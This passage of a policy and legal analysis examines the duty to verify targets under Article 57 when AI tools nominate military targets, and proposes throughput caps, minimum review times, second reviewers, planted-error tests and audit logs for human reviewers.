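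Weak demand may be the larger obstacle. Larry Lewis, the former government adviser on civilian harm, points out that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent it. Palantir reportedly added functions for finding inconsistent intelligence only after the Minab strike. Much of the underlying technology already exists, but someone has to order it for this purpose. For example, a detection model trained to outline missile launchers will not outline playgrounds until someone pays people to label thousands of playground images.

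## What the law of war requires of a reviewer short of time

Additional Protocol I is a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking it. An object such as a building is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. The duty therefore covers most of what vetting and validation are supposed to establish.

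Quéguiner (2006) explains in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* that Article 57 requires a commander to use the most effective means reasonably available, and to use them systematically, but not to be right every time. If time passes between the decision and the attack, someone must update the information, so re-vetting can be a legal duty as well as good practice. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack.

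The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but customary law, which arises from the general practice of states, still binds them. *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005), part of a study for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that the duty to take all feasible precautions is customary in every kind of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applies the customary duty to verify targets to the war with Iran.

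The Pentagon accepts a duty to verify too. In July 2023, it added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets to its Law of War Manual, according to Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. No later revision is known. Under the updated manual, people and objects are also presumed to be protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. When the Pentagon announced the changes, it said the law does not prevent commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments of the information they have. This protects a commander who decides quickly on good information, but it does not specify how much information he should have gathered first.

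### What "feasible" means

Britain and several other states read "feasible" as what is practicable given the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. Quéguiner reports that Britain's first version of this definition singled out circumstances relevant to the success of military operations, which seemed to let armed forces put their own interests first. Britain added the humanitarian considerations when it ratified the Protocol. Algeria's declaration, which the UN agency WIPO publishes, refers to the "information and means available at the time."

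A. P. V. Rogers, a British military lawyer, said that the circumstances relevant to how much checking is feasible include the available staff and the time to decide. A platoon under mortar fire may therefore check less than a headquarters planning next week's strikes. A reviewer with six minutes for each target could argue that more than six minutes of checking is not feasible.

Feasibility determines only how much checking the attacker must do. According to Quéguiner, the commander must also be convinced, on all the information he has, that the target is military before he attacks it. Bombing on suspicion alone violates the law. If a reviewer has used her six minutes as well as anyone could and still cannot tell whether a building is a barracks or a school, she may have done everything feasible, but she has no basis for approving the strike.

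### When the attacker creates the shortage

In the earlier example, 50 reviewers could spend 30 minutes on each of 1,000 targets a day, but only six minutes on each of 5,000. If "feasible" meant whatever fits into the time available, a commander could reduce the legal requirement from 30 minutes to six by setting the software to nominate more targets, and would then owe each civilian less care.

The wording of Article 57 also counts against such an excuse. Its opening paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations. Quéguiner reads this requirement as covering more than attacks and as capable of creating duties of its own. Operations include activities that armed forces carry out "with a view to combat", and these arguably include deciding how many targets to nominate and how many analysts to assign. If so, a commander could breach the duty weeks before anyone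 reviewed a target.

Rogers considered a similar problem, in which pilots would have to fly dangerously low to identify a target. He concluded that the attack should not go ahead if flying lower was too risky, civilians might die because nobody had verified the target, and friendly forces were in no immediate danger. Danger to a pilot is a much better reason for skipping a check than a long queue of targets, so if that danger does not justify attacking an unverified target, the queue cannot either.

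A state may also create the shortage by cutting staff. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) criticises Hegseth for removing senior military lawyers and abolishing the teams that studied where civilians were. The law sets no minimum number of reviewers, just as, in Quéguiner's account, it does not require states to own sophisticated reconnaissance equipment. But a force with fewer reviewers can verify fewer targets, and each target still takes as much work to verify.

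The argument for striking quickly is that speed may decide the outcome. Striking 1,000 targets in a day might paralyse an enemy's command before it can respond, while spreading the same strikes over a week would give the enemy time to fire missiles and move launchers into towns. A longer war could also kill more civilians. States take military considerations into account when judging which precautions are feasible, so a commander may give these effects some weight.

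He may also have less control over the pace than his critics assume. The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 says AI will "increase the tempo of operations", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' own AI may require completely autonomous systems. Waiting an hour to strike back could be fatal if the enemy's software can find a headquarters in minutes.

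Lack of time is a good argument for a shorter check on targets that would otherwise escape or attack, but a much weaker one for everything else on the same list. Needing to destroy 40 launchers tonight does not mean a commander must also destroy 400 warehouses by morning. The better view is that a shortage of time excuses a shorter check only where delaying that particular strike would cause a serious military disadvantage, and even then the commander must be convinced that the target is military.

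Woodcock and Dorsey warn that if high-tempo targeting becomes normal, people may start to judge "reasonable" conduct and "feasible" precautions by that pace, and accept more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. This is plausible because the usual test is what a reasonable commander would have done, and lawyers judge that partly by what commanders usually do.

Software could also make the legal standard stricter, because a commander who uses AI to find targets cannot claim that it is unavailable for checking them. If a force can compare 5,000 targets with public maps overnight, that comparison is a reasonably available means of verification, and on Quéguiner's reading the force must use it.

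### A planned opening strike

Suppose a force plans to begin a war with strikes on 1,000 targets and has verified 700 of them by the chosen night. It can postpone the attack, leave out the other 300, or strike them without verifying them. It might lose surprise if it postpones, but usually not if it leaves out the 300, since the other 700 strikes would go ahead.

Some of the 300 may be too important to leave out, such as radars that would guide missiles towards the attacking aircraft. Planners know in advance which ones these are and can have them verified first. If an old record lists a building as a barracks, the risk that soldiers will leave before the second night is not evidence that they are there now.

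A deadline set by the enemy can reduce how much checking is feasible. A force that learns at midnight of an attack due at dawn, for example, may have only a few hours to plan its opening strike. Which side started the war makes no difference, because the law on conducting hostilities applies equally to aggressors and defenders. An aggressor's troops may also check less when they come under fire, and a defender with two weeks to prepare a strike cannot claim that it had only minutes.

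The strike on the school in Minab came on the first day of a US campaign, after commanders reportedly overrode warnings to re-vet old records. Human Rights Watch concludes that the strike broke the law and cannot be called "a blameless mistake". Woodcock and Dorsey write that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless. Both assessments depend on press reports of findings that the Pentagon has not published. If the reports are accurate, it will be hard to argue that re-vetting was not feasible, because the building could not move and the United States had chosen the date of the attack.

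The start of Israel's 2023 air campaign is harder to judge. Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, calculates in Opinio Juris that Israel struck about 36 targets an hour in the first 100 hours. He guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at any time and doubts that they could have reviewed so many targets diligently. On his figures, a lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which might be enough to answer a simple legal question but not to check the intelligence as well.

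Cox, a former military lawyer who says he took part in thousands of target reviews, points out in a reply to Elliott that not every file needs a lawyer. He considers legal review of every file good practice when staffing allows, and says he aimed to train commanders to recognise legal problems themselves. Article 57 supports him insofar as it requires verification without specifying who must do it. Elliott's stronger argument is that many of the targets struck in the first week were probably not urgent. Israel had no ground troops in Gaza on 8 October, so Elliott sees rockets as the main threat to its forces, and he doubts that all 3,600 targets were active launch sites.

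### A fleeting target

The case for a short check is clearest when the enemy controls the deadline, as with a launcher that will leave in ten minutes. Quéguiner accepts that such targets call for a faster analysis based on criteria the force has set in advance, but the procedure must still leave room for precautions. He cites a Human Rights Watch investigation of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which found that estimates of civilian harm usually worked rather well for planned targets. When targets appeared suddenly, staff lacked time for precise estimates, and the bombing was often disproportionate.

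A headquarters can use up part of the available time itself. If the launcher's case waits eight minutes behind routine nominations, the reviewer has only two of the ten minutes the enemy allowed. The force is responsible for most of that shortage because it could have kept a few reviewers free for urgent cases.

A target can also be fleeting without being urgent. A suspected junior fighter who comes home at night may leave in the morning, but he will probably return the next evening. Unless he is about to take part in an attack, the force loses little by waiting a day to learn who he is. It would therefore be hard to argue that the target's movements justified the 20-second checks an Israeli officer described. The officer said the checks were that short because staff trusted the program, which raises a different legal problem.

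### Relying on a tool's average accuracy

If a program is right about 90% of the people it nominates as targets, a commander may treat that accuracy as evidence, much as he would an informant's past reliability. The law sets no percentage at which he may attack, and lawyers disagree about how certain he must be.

The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. It has a similar rule for places such as homes and schools. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol says that even slight doubt obliges planners to seek more information, a standard that several scholars consider too strict. The United States used to deny that these rules were customary law. It abandoned that position in the 2023 manual, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a commentary from West Point's Lieber Institute.

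A lawyer who advised on strikes objects to the change in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, arguing that doubt almost always exists in targeting and that the manual does not define how much certainty overcomes the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, also finds the revisions confusing to implement. Setting a fixed percentage of certainty might not solve the problem. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that treating certainty as a single threshold does not reflect how armed forces choose targets.

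A commander who doesn't know the exact level of certainty required for an attack still has a duty to verify the target whenever more checking is feasible. Certainty of 90% might be enough to attack a man about whom nobody could learn anything more. But if ten minutes with his file could show that he is a police officer, someone has to spend those ten minutes, however accurate the program is on average.

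Quéguiner takes a stricter view of attacks on specific individuals, requiring definite knowledge of the person's name and function. He criticises American strikes in Iraq in 2003 that relied partly on tracing satellite phones, because a phone may have changed hands. A program that marks people for resembling known fighters would fail his test unless staff confirmed each person's identity and function. Andersin adds that such programs find correlations, but deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities requires assessing what that person is doing in a particular situation. She concludes that armed forces need enough staff to review the recommendations.

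The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of a UN war crimes tribunal said that a few failures do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they work in a very high percentage of cases. Quéguiner replies that a single strike can still be a violation, and that failures oblige a force to adjust its precautions. The committee was also discussing precautions that a force had taken, so its reasoning does not justify skipping verification because a program is usually right.

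### What a reviewer must do with doubt

According to Quéguiner, aircrew who see something at the target that suggests it is protected, such as a red cross, must suspend the attack, report what they have seen and ask for confirmation. They may not continue unless they receive further information showing that the target is military. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who sees a warning that a record is ten years old should hold the target until someone has looked at newer evidence. A senior officer's signature does not resolve her doubt unless the officer has information that she lacks.

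The last person to approve a wrong target is not automatically legally responsible for the mistake. According to Quéguiner, intelligence services are responsible for unreliable information, and planners and commanders for wrong decisions made through incompetence, negligence or bad faith. A state can be responsible for negligence even when nobody has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch says that an individual commits a war crime only by acting deliberately or recklessly. A junior analyst who misses an error after an honest six-minute check is therefore unlikely to have committed one. A commander who knew that six minutes was too short and kept raising the number of nominations would have a much weaker defence.

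## Proposals for throughput limits and mandatory independent checks

The legal duty to verify targets sets no limit on how many targets a headquarters may take on in a day and no minimum time for each review. Governments could set both as policy. Most of the rules they have written so far either concern weapons that choose targets on their own or require a person to make the final decision.

### Rules that already exist

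The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023. The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Liang notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive may cover a weapon that points out targets to its own operator. But if Maven proposes a building as a target, an officer accepts it and a pilot bombs it, the bomb is an ordinary weapon and the directive has little bearing on Maven. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, calls a plan to extend the directive to such tools a "big change."

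On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. Kane and Chaudhry report that the memorandum lists assurance, meaning checks that AI is reliable and lawful, among its four main aims but does not assign this work to any office or fund it.

The Pentagon's December 2023 instruction on civilian harm covers military operations in general, so it applies whether a person or a program nominated the target. It assigns responsibility for preventing, investigating and responding to harm, but does not limit the number of targets per reviewer. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that the written policy was still intact in July 2026, but its resources had shrunk drastically.

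Allied and international rules are broader but vaguer, and none of the texts described here sets a maximum workload or a minimum review. NATO adopted principles in 2021 that call for accountable, traceable and reliable AI, and it bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Britain's 2024 directive on AI in defence applies to the whole ministry and requires its branches to name senior officers responsible for AI. The American-led political declaration on military AI expressly includes decision-support systems, but it is not binding. The documents from the intergovernmental summits in The Hague (2023), Seoul (2024) and A Coruña (2026) are not binding either, and neither the United States nor China endorsed the last one. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked governments for their views.

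### Bills in Congress

American lawmakers introduced at least seven bills on military AI in 2026. Several would mainly require that a person make the decision. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would ban using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026). Three House members from both parties want a person to make the final decision whenever US forces use lethal force, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). An officer who approves a name after 20 seconds could satisfy such a rule. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher, told a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control", according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

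Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill comes closer to a mandatory second check, because it would require a person to review uncertain or anomalous outputs. But this depends on the software measuring its own uncertainty accurately. An experimental Air Force program was right 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, so few of its mistakes would have been sent for review.

The Senate committee's version of the annual defence bill covers AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. It would make the Pentagon keep records of how systems select targets, train staff to question and override AI outputs, and sort systems into two tiers by how much human judgment they need. The House version would have the Pentagon extend its directive to tools for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", but would let it decide more of the detail. The House passed its bill by 219 votes to 206 on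 22 July, while the Senate had not yet begun debating its own, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The two chambers would still have to agree on a single text.

Just Security finds that none of the Senate proposals limits the pace or scale of operations, and the US military tends to resist such limits. The Just Security analysis does not settle how much time a reviewer needs or whether anyone can exercise independent judgment over hundreds of recommendations under pressure. A cap would have to be based on answers to those questions.

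### A cap tied to the number of reviewers

The closest published model is the framework for AI agents mentioned earlier, with its maximum workload per reviewer. For targeting, let c be the number of reviewers, h the hours each works in a day, k the number of independent reviews per target and t the hours per review. Then:

Daily cap = c × h / (k × t)

Fifty reviewers working ten hours a day have 500 hours for reviews. If each target needs two independent half-hour reviews, they can vet at most 500 targets a day. A workable cap has to be lower, because vetting that many would take every minute of the reviewers' time and queues would form whenever nominations arrived in bunches.

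| Rule | Targets a day |
|---|---|
| One 30-minute review for each target | 1,000 |
| Two independent 30-minute reviews | 500 |
| The same, with a fifth of reviewers' time kept free | 400 |
| The same, with 15% of reviewed cases coming back for another round | 340 |

This cap happens to be close to the number of targets US forces struck in the Iran war, about 340 a day on average. These reviewers would have needed about three days to check the first day's 1,000 targets, which is too long to wait before striking a launcher in the open but not a barracks. The half hour per review is also an invented figure. If each review took five hours, the cap would fall to 34 targets a day.

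The drawback of a cap is that many good targets would go unexamined. If tools can nominate 5,000 targets a day and 98% of them are correct, a cap of 340 would exclude more than 4,500 correct ones. But a force with aircraft for only 400 strikes a day would lose at most 60 strikes a day to the cap, plus any it could not carry out because reviewers rejected the target.

A headquarters could evade the cap by changing what it counts as a target. If one entry can cover a compound with 12 buildings, staff can nominate 12 times as many buildings without exceeding the limit. A school inside an old base boundary could also pass as part of the base this way. The cap should therefore count buildings and people. The software should stop forwarding cases once the cap is reached, because a long list of unreviewed targets would tempt a commander who was short of targets. A headquarters could also raise a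 cap based on the number of reviewers by counting untrained staff.

William Bender, a retired general who was the US Air Force's chief information officer, supports legislative oversight of such tools but worries that restrictions will not loosen quickly enough as AI improves. Setting the cap by formula helps, because the cap rises automatically when better software shortens a review. But the headquarters should first have to show that reviewers catch as many errors in the shorter time.

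### Minimum times and maximum ages

A minimum review time seems the most direct answer to 20-second approvals, but it may not make reviewers examine each target for longer. Suppose the software locks the approval button for 30 minutes after a reviewer opens a folder. She can open 30 folders at once, spend a minute on each and approve them all when the timer runs out. A reviewer who opens one at a time may read for two minutes and wait for 28. In the laboratory, making people wait before they answered did not remove the tendency to miss rare errors.

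The rule can also waste time on easy cases. If 200 of 1,000 nominations are duplicates or obvious mistakes that take a minute to reject, holding each for half an hour wastes about 97 of the reviewers' 500 hours. A better rule would apply only to approvals, let each reviewer open only one folder at a time, and require her to record something she could know only from the evidence, such as what the newest image shows at the entrance.

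The coalition against ISIS tried a stricter minimum by requiring hours of uninterrupted drone video, so the waiting produced evidence. But the rule applied only to planned targets, and in the first year most strikes were against targets found at short notice. When a minimum covers only one targeting process, more strikes may go through the other.

A maximum age for intelligence would keep a target with outdated intelligence off the strike list until someone checked it again. For example, rechecking 1,000 buildings every 30 days, at two hours each, would take 2,000 hours a month, or seven analysts working ten hours a day without a day off. That small team could keep the list current if it worked throughout peacetime, but it could not recheck all 1,000 records if they expired the night before a war.

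An age limit on target information would have to be much shorter for a launcher than for a bridge. The Defense Intelligence Agency's rechecking rule was a limit of this kind, and staff reportedly fell far behind on it. Without enough people to recheck targets, either the limit stops strikes or someone overrides it.

### Slowing down when rejections fall

A headquarters could also slow its tools automatically when reviewers reject unusually few targets. If reviewers normally reject 80 of 1,000 nominations a day, the number would fall below 55 by chance less than once a year, so a count that low would be a reliable sign that something had changed.

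A drop in the rejection rate could mean that reviewers have stopped reading the folders, or that a new version of the tool is making fewer mistakes. If the tool has improved, a permanent limit on nominations would penalize the headquarters for buying better software. The limit should last about a week, while auditors re-examine a sample of approvals and measure how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

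A fixed trigger is also easy to game. Reviewers who need 80 rejections can send back folders for spelling mistakes, and whoever runs the tool can let through more duplicates for them to reject. Planted errors are harder to game, so a fall in the share of planted errors that reviewers catch would be a better trigger than a fall in rejections.

Someone outside the targeting staff should control the throughput limit. Gaube and colleagues describe specialists who follow results across cases and a compliance layer that enforces the rules, and the compliance layer could take on that role. If superiors judge the officer who can lift the limit by the number of targets, the limit will probably not stay in place for long.

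### A second reviewer and a red team

Requiring two reviews of each target halves the throughput cap, as would giving one reviewer twice as long. Under the earlier assumptions about review time, one person working for an hour catches 96% of wrong targets, the same as two people who each work for half an hour and make independent mistakes. Adding a second reviewer is better than giving the first more time only if the first has settled on an answer and stopped looking, or if the second has different evidence. Experiments with hurried reviewers suggest that people do stop looking once they have seen a machine's answer.

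The second reviewer should not see the first reviewer's decision or the software's summary. Even then, she knows that someone suspects the building, because it was sent to her. The headquarters could hide this by mixing in buildings that no one has nominated and asking her what each one is.

Two reviewers also reject more correct targets than one. If each wrongly rejects 5% of them and either can stop a strike, the force loses nearly 10%. Someone would also have to settle their disagreements. If there were 500 targets a day and 2% were wrong, two such reviewers would disagree about 50 times a day. Half an hour of a third person's time on each disagreement would add 25 hours of work. Breast screening programmes have used double reading on a large scale, but no published trial has tested it in a targeting staff.

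Clark points out that conventional planning already involves many people with different expertise, which creates checks and balances. These people may notice errors that nobody is assigned to find. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a team of 20 that does the work of 2,000. Such a team has far fewer people who might object, so a formal second review partly replaces the protection lost when software reduces the staff.

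A red team goes further, because its job is to argue that the target is wrong. The Pentagon's 2022 action plan on civilian harm called for red teams to counter biases that lead staff to misidentify targets. Five people who spent two hours on each case could challenge 25 a day, or 5% of the 500, so they would have to concentrate on places such as buildings near schools. Commanders could evade the check by sending cases too late to be properly challenged, or by noting the objections and striking anyway. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) also wants the Pentagon to invest in red-teaming, but he means testing AI systems for weaknesses before anyone relies on them. That would find faults in a detection program, whereas a team that challenges individual target folders might discover that a proposed target is a school.

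### Named officers, planted errors and logs

Before the Minab strike, senior officers could reportedly approve a flagged target without re-vetting it. A stronger rule would require a named officer to write down why the strike could not wait and what evidence addressed the warning. In the earlier example, an officer clears 600 warnings in 100 minutes. If each explanation took ten minutes to write, clearing them would take 100 hours. The officer would then have a reason to send most of them for re-vetting and override only a few urgent ones.

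Reviewers could evade a requirement for written reasons by pasting the same paragraph 600 times or having a language model write them. Random checks by someone outside the chain of command would make such evasion riskier. Delegation can also weaken the requirement. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require an accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements", so one signature might cover every warehouse in a province.

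Gillibrand's bill would require senior Pentagon leaders to approve high-consequence uses of AI, including lethal targeting, and notify Congress, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*. They would approve the use of a tool, not each target it nominates. A critic quoted by Responsible Statecraft doubts the requirement would be much of a restraint, because one of the officials involved, Emil Michael, has strongly advocated military AI.

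A headquarters could test whether any of these checks work by planting errors among the targets. Airport security already tests screeners this way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If 25 of the 500 targets a day were fakes with known errors, they would take up 25 of the reviewers' 500 hours. After a month, the headquarters would know what share of the planted errors its reviewers catch, to within about three percentage points. But staff might warn one another about the fakes, or managers might plant only easy ones, so an outside team should write them.

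Kane and Chaudhry similarly propose that Congress pay universities and federally funded research centres to measure how closely operators scrutinise AI output at the pace of real operations, and to repeat tests of the tools with each new model version. In its defence act for 2026, Congress had already authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI governance. By August, the deadlines had passed and the Pentagon had set up none of the three.

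Audit logs are the most popular proposal in Congress, probably because they take almost none of reviewers' time. MeriTalk reports that Schiff's bill would require records of decision-making and target selection for review after an attack, and the Senate committee's text has a similar requirement. Just Security finds that the bills give little guidance on what to keep. A useful log would record which documents the reviewer opened and for how long, what the software recommended, and who overrode each warning. It would also have to preserve the exact data and model version, because investigators who rerun a tool with newer data may get a different answer. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the congressional hearing that small changes in input can produce substantially different outputs from statistical AI.

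A reviewer can defeat a timer in the log by leaving a folder open while she does something else. A bigger weakness is that the log may go unread. The Senate text would also create a database of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, but reports on Minab suggest that the warning software worked and people bypassed it. A database limited to technical failures could miss such a case. The database should also cover overridden warnings and strikes that harmed civilians, even if every program worked as designed.

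### More reviewers and civilian-harm staff

Hiring more reviewers would raise the cap without lowering the standard. At the workable rate in the table, doubling the number of reviewers from 50 to 100 would allow 680 targets a day. Reviewing all 5,000 nominations would take about 735 people. Kane and Chaudhry report that engineers can wait most of a year for a security clearance before they start meaningful work. If intelligence analysts face similar delays, a headquarters cannot fix a reviewer shortage by hiring during a 40-day war.

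Civilian-harm specialists would add fewer reviews than analysts would, but their reviews would be more independent. US law requires the Pentagon to operate a centre for civilian protection, but Military Times reports that a Pentagon inspector general's review in May 2026 found that staff had left or moved to other work, funding for a database on civilian harm had ended, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. A legal requirement to have an office does little unless it also specifies how many people must work there.

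Senator Mark Kelly's bill would write a civilian-harm office into law. To be effective, such a law would also need to set minimum staffing and require consultation with the office about certain targets. Otherwise, a force could comply on paper by staffing the office with one person, as US Central Command did for a time.

### The case for speed

Defenders of fast targeting argue that delay gets people on their own side killed. The Washington Institute reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force special operations, credits AI with cutting the time needed to send threat warnings to aircrews in the Iran war from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A cap on target nominations would not affect that benefit, because warning a pilot about a missile does not require anyone to approve a strike. Their argument is much stronger when troops are under fire or a launcher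 is about to fire.

Missile defence cannot wait in a queue. Patriot and Aegis, two American air-defence systems, have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically since the 1980s when operators switch on that mode. An exemption for immediate defence is therefore sensible, and it puts civilians at relatively little risk when the target is a missile in the air. The exemption should not cover testing. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, a Pentagon advisory panel found that operators had no way to question their sensor data once the system's assumptions failed.

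Commanders could easily use the exemption to avoid the rule, because they can describe almost any strike as defensive. A narrow version would cover weapons in flight and forces that are attacking or visibly about to attack. Staff would count the exempt strikes separately and review a sample afterwards. A headquarters that reported half of its strikes on buildings as immediate defence should be asked why.

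Others argue that adversaries will not wait. Ross Coffman, a retired general, told Task & Purpose that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace people with AI, and gave the example of a weapon that detects movement and fires automatically. He offered no evidence in the article, and such a weapon would not necessarily force the United States to nominate buildings faster. David Deptula, another retired general, raises a more serious objection in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine). He doubts that a targeting system built for fighting insurgents would suit the pace and scale of a war with China. The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan claims its approach can scale to such a war, but nobody has tested this.

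Preparing lists in peacetime addresses part of Deptula's objection. At 340 targets a day, 50 reviewers could check 10,000 in a month. Re-vetting all of them every 30 days, at two hours each, would take another 67 analysts, which a large military could supply. But a prepared list cannot include a launcher that the enemy hides in a new place on the fifth day. Once the enemy disperses, there might not be room under the cap for every new target, and a force might miss some that later killed its soldiers. Giving priority to urgent military targets would reduce that loss but not eliminate it.

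Planned air strikes allow more than a few seconds for review. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a 72-hour US planning cycle for each day's sorties. Two half-hour reviews can take place while other staff assign aircraft, so they need not delay the strike if the queue is short. The two researchers want AI to shorten the cycle while preserving human judgment. If the cycle fell to 24 hours, a headquarters that received 340 targets a day would have to keep fewer than 340 in review at any one time to finish within the cycle.

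The last argument for speed is that it wins wars sooner. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, says US forces achieved their military objectives in Iran in less than 40 days. Steckler writes that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes without leading to strategic success, and compares the number of strikes to the bomb counts of the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of progress. Neither can show what would have happened with fewer strikes. A commander who wants to waive a cap because speed will shorten the war should have to say which targets would shorten it, and those could go to the front of the queue.

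Safeguards might even help armed forces adopt AI. Steckler expects trust in the systems to determine how widely people use them, so he wants to modernise testing and oversight rather than remove them. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that operators bypass tools they do not trust. This argument is persuasive when a tool's mistakes endanger its users, but less so when the tool nominates buildings in another country, because its users may trust it for years without learning which of those buildings were schools.
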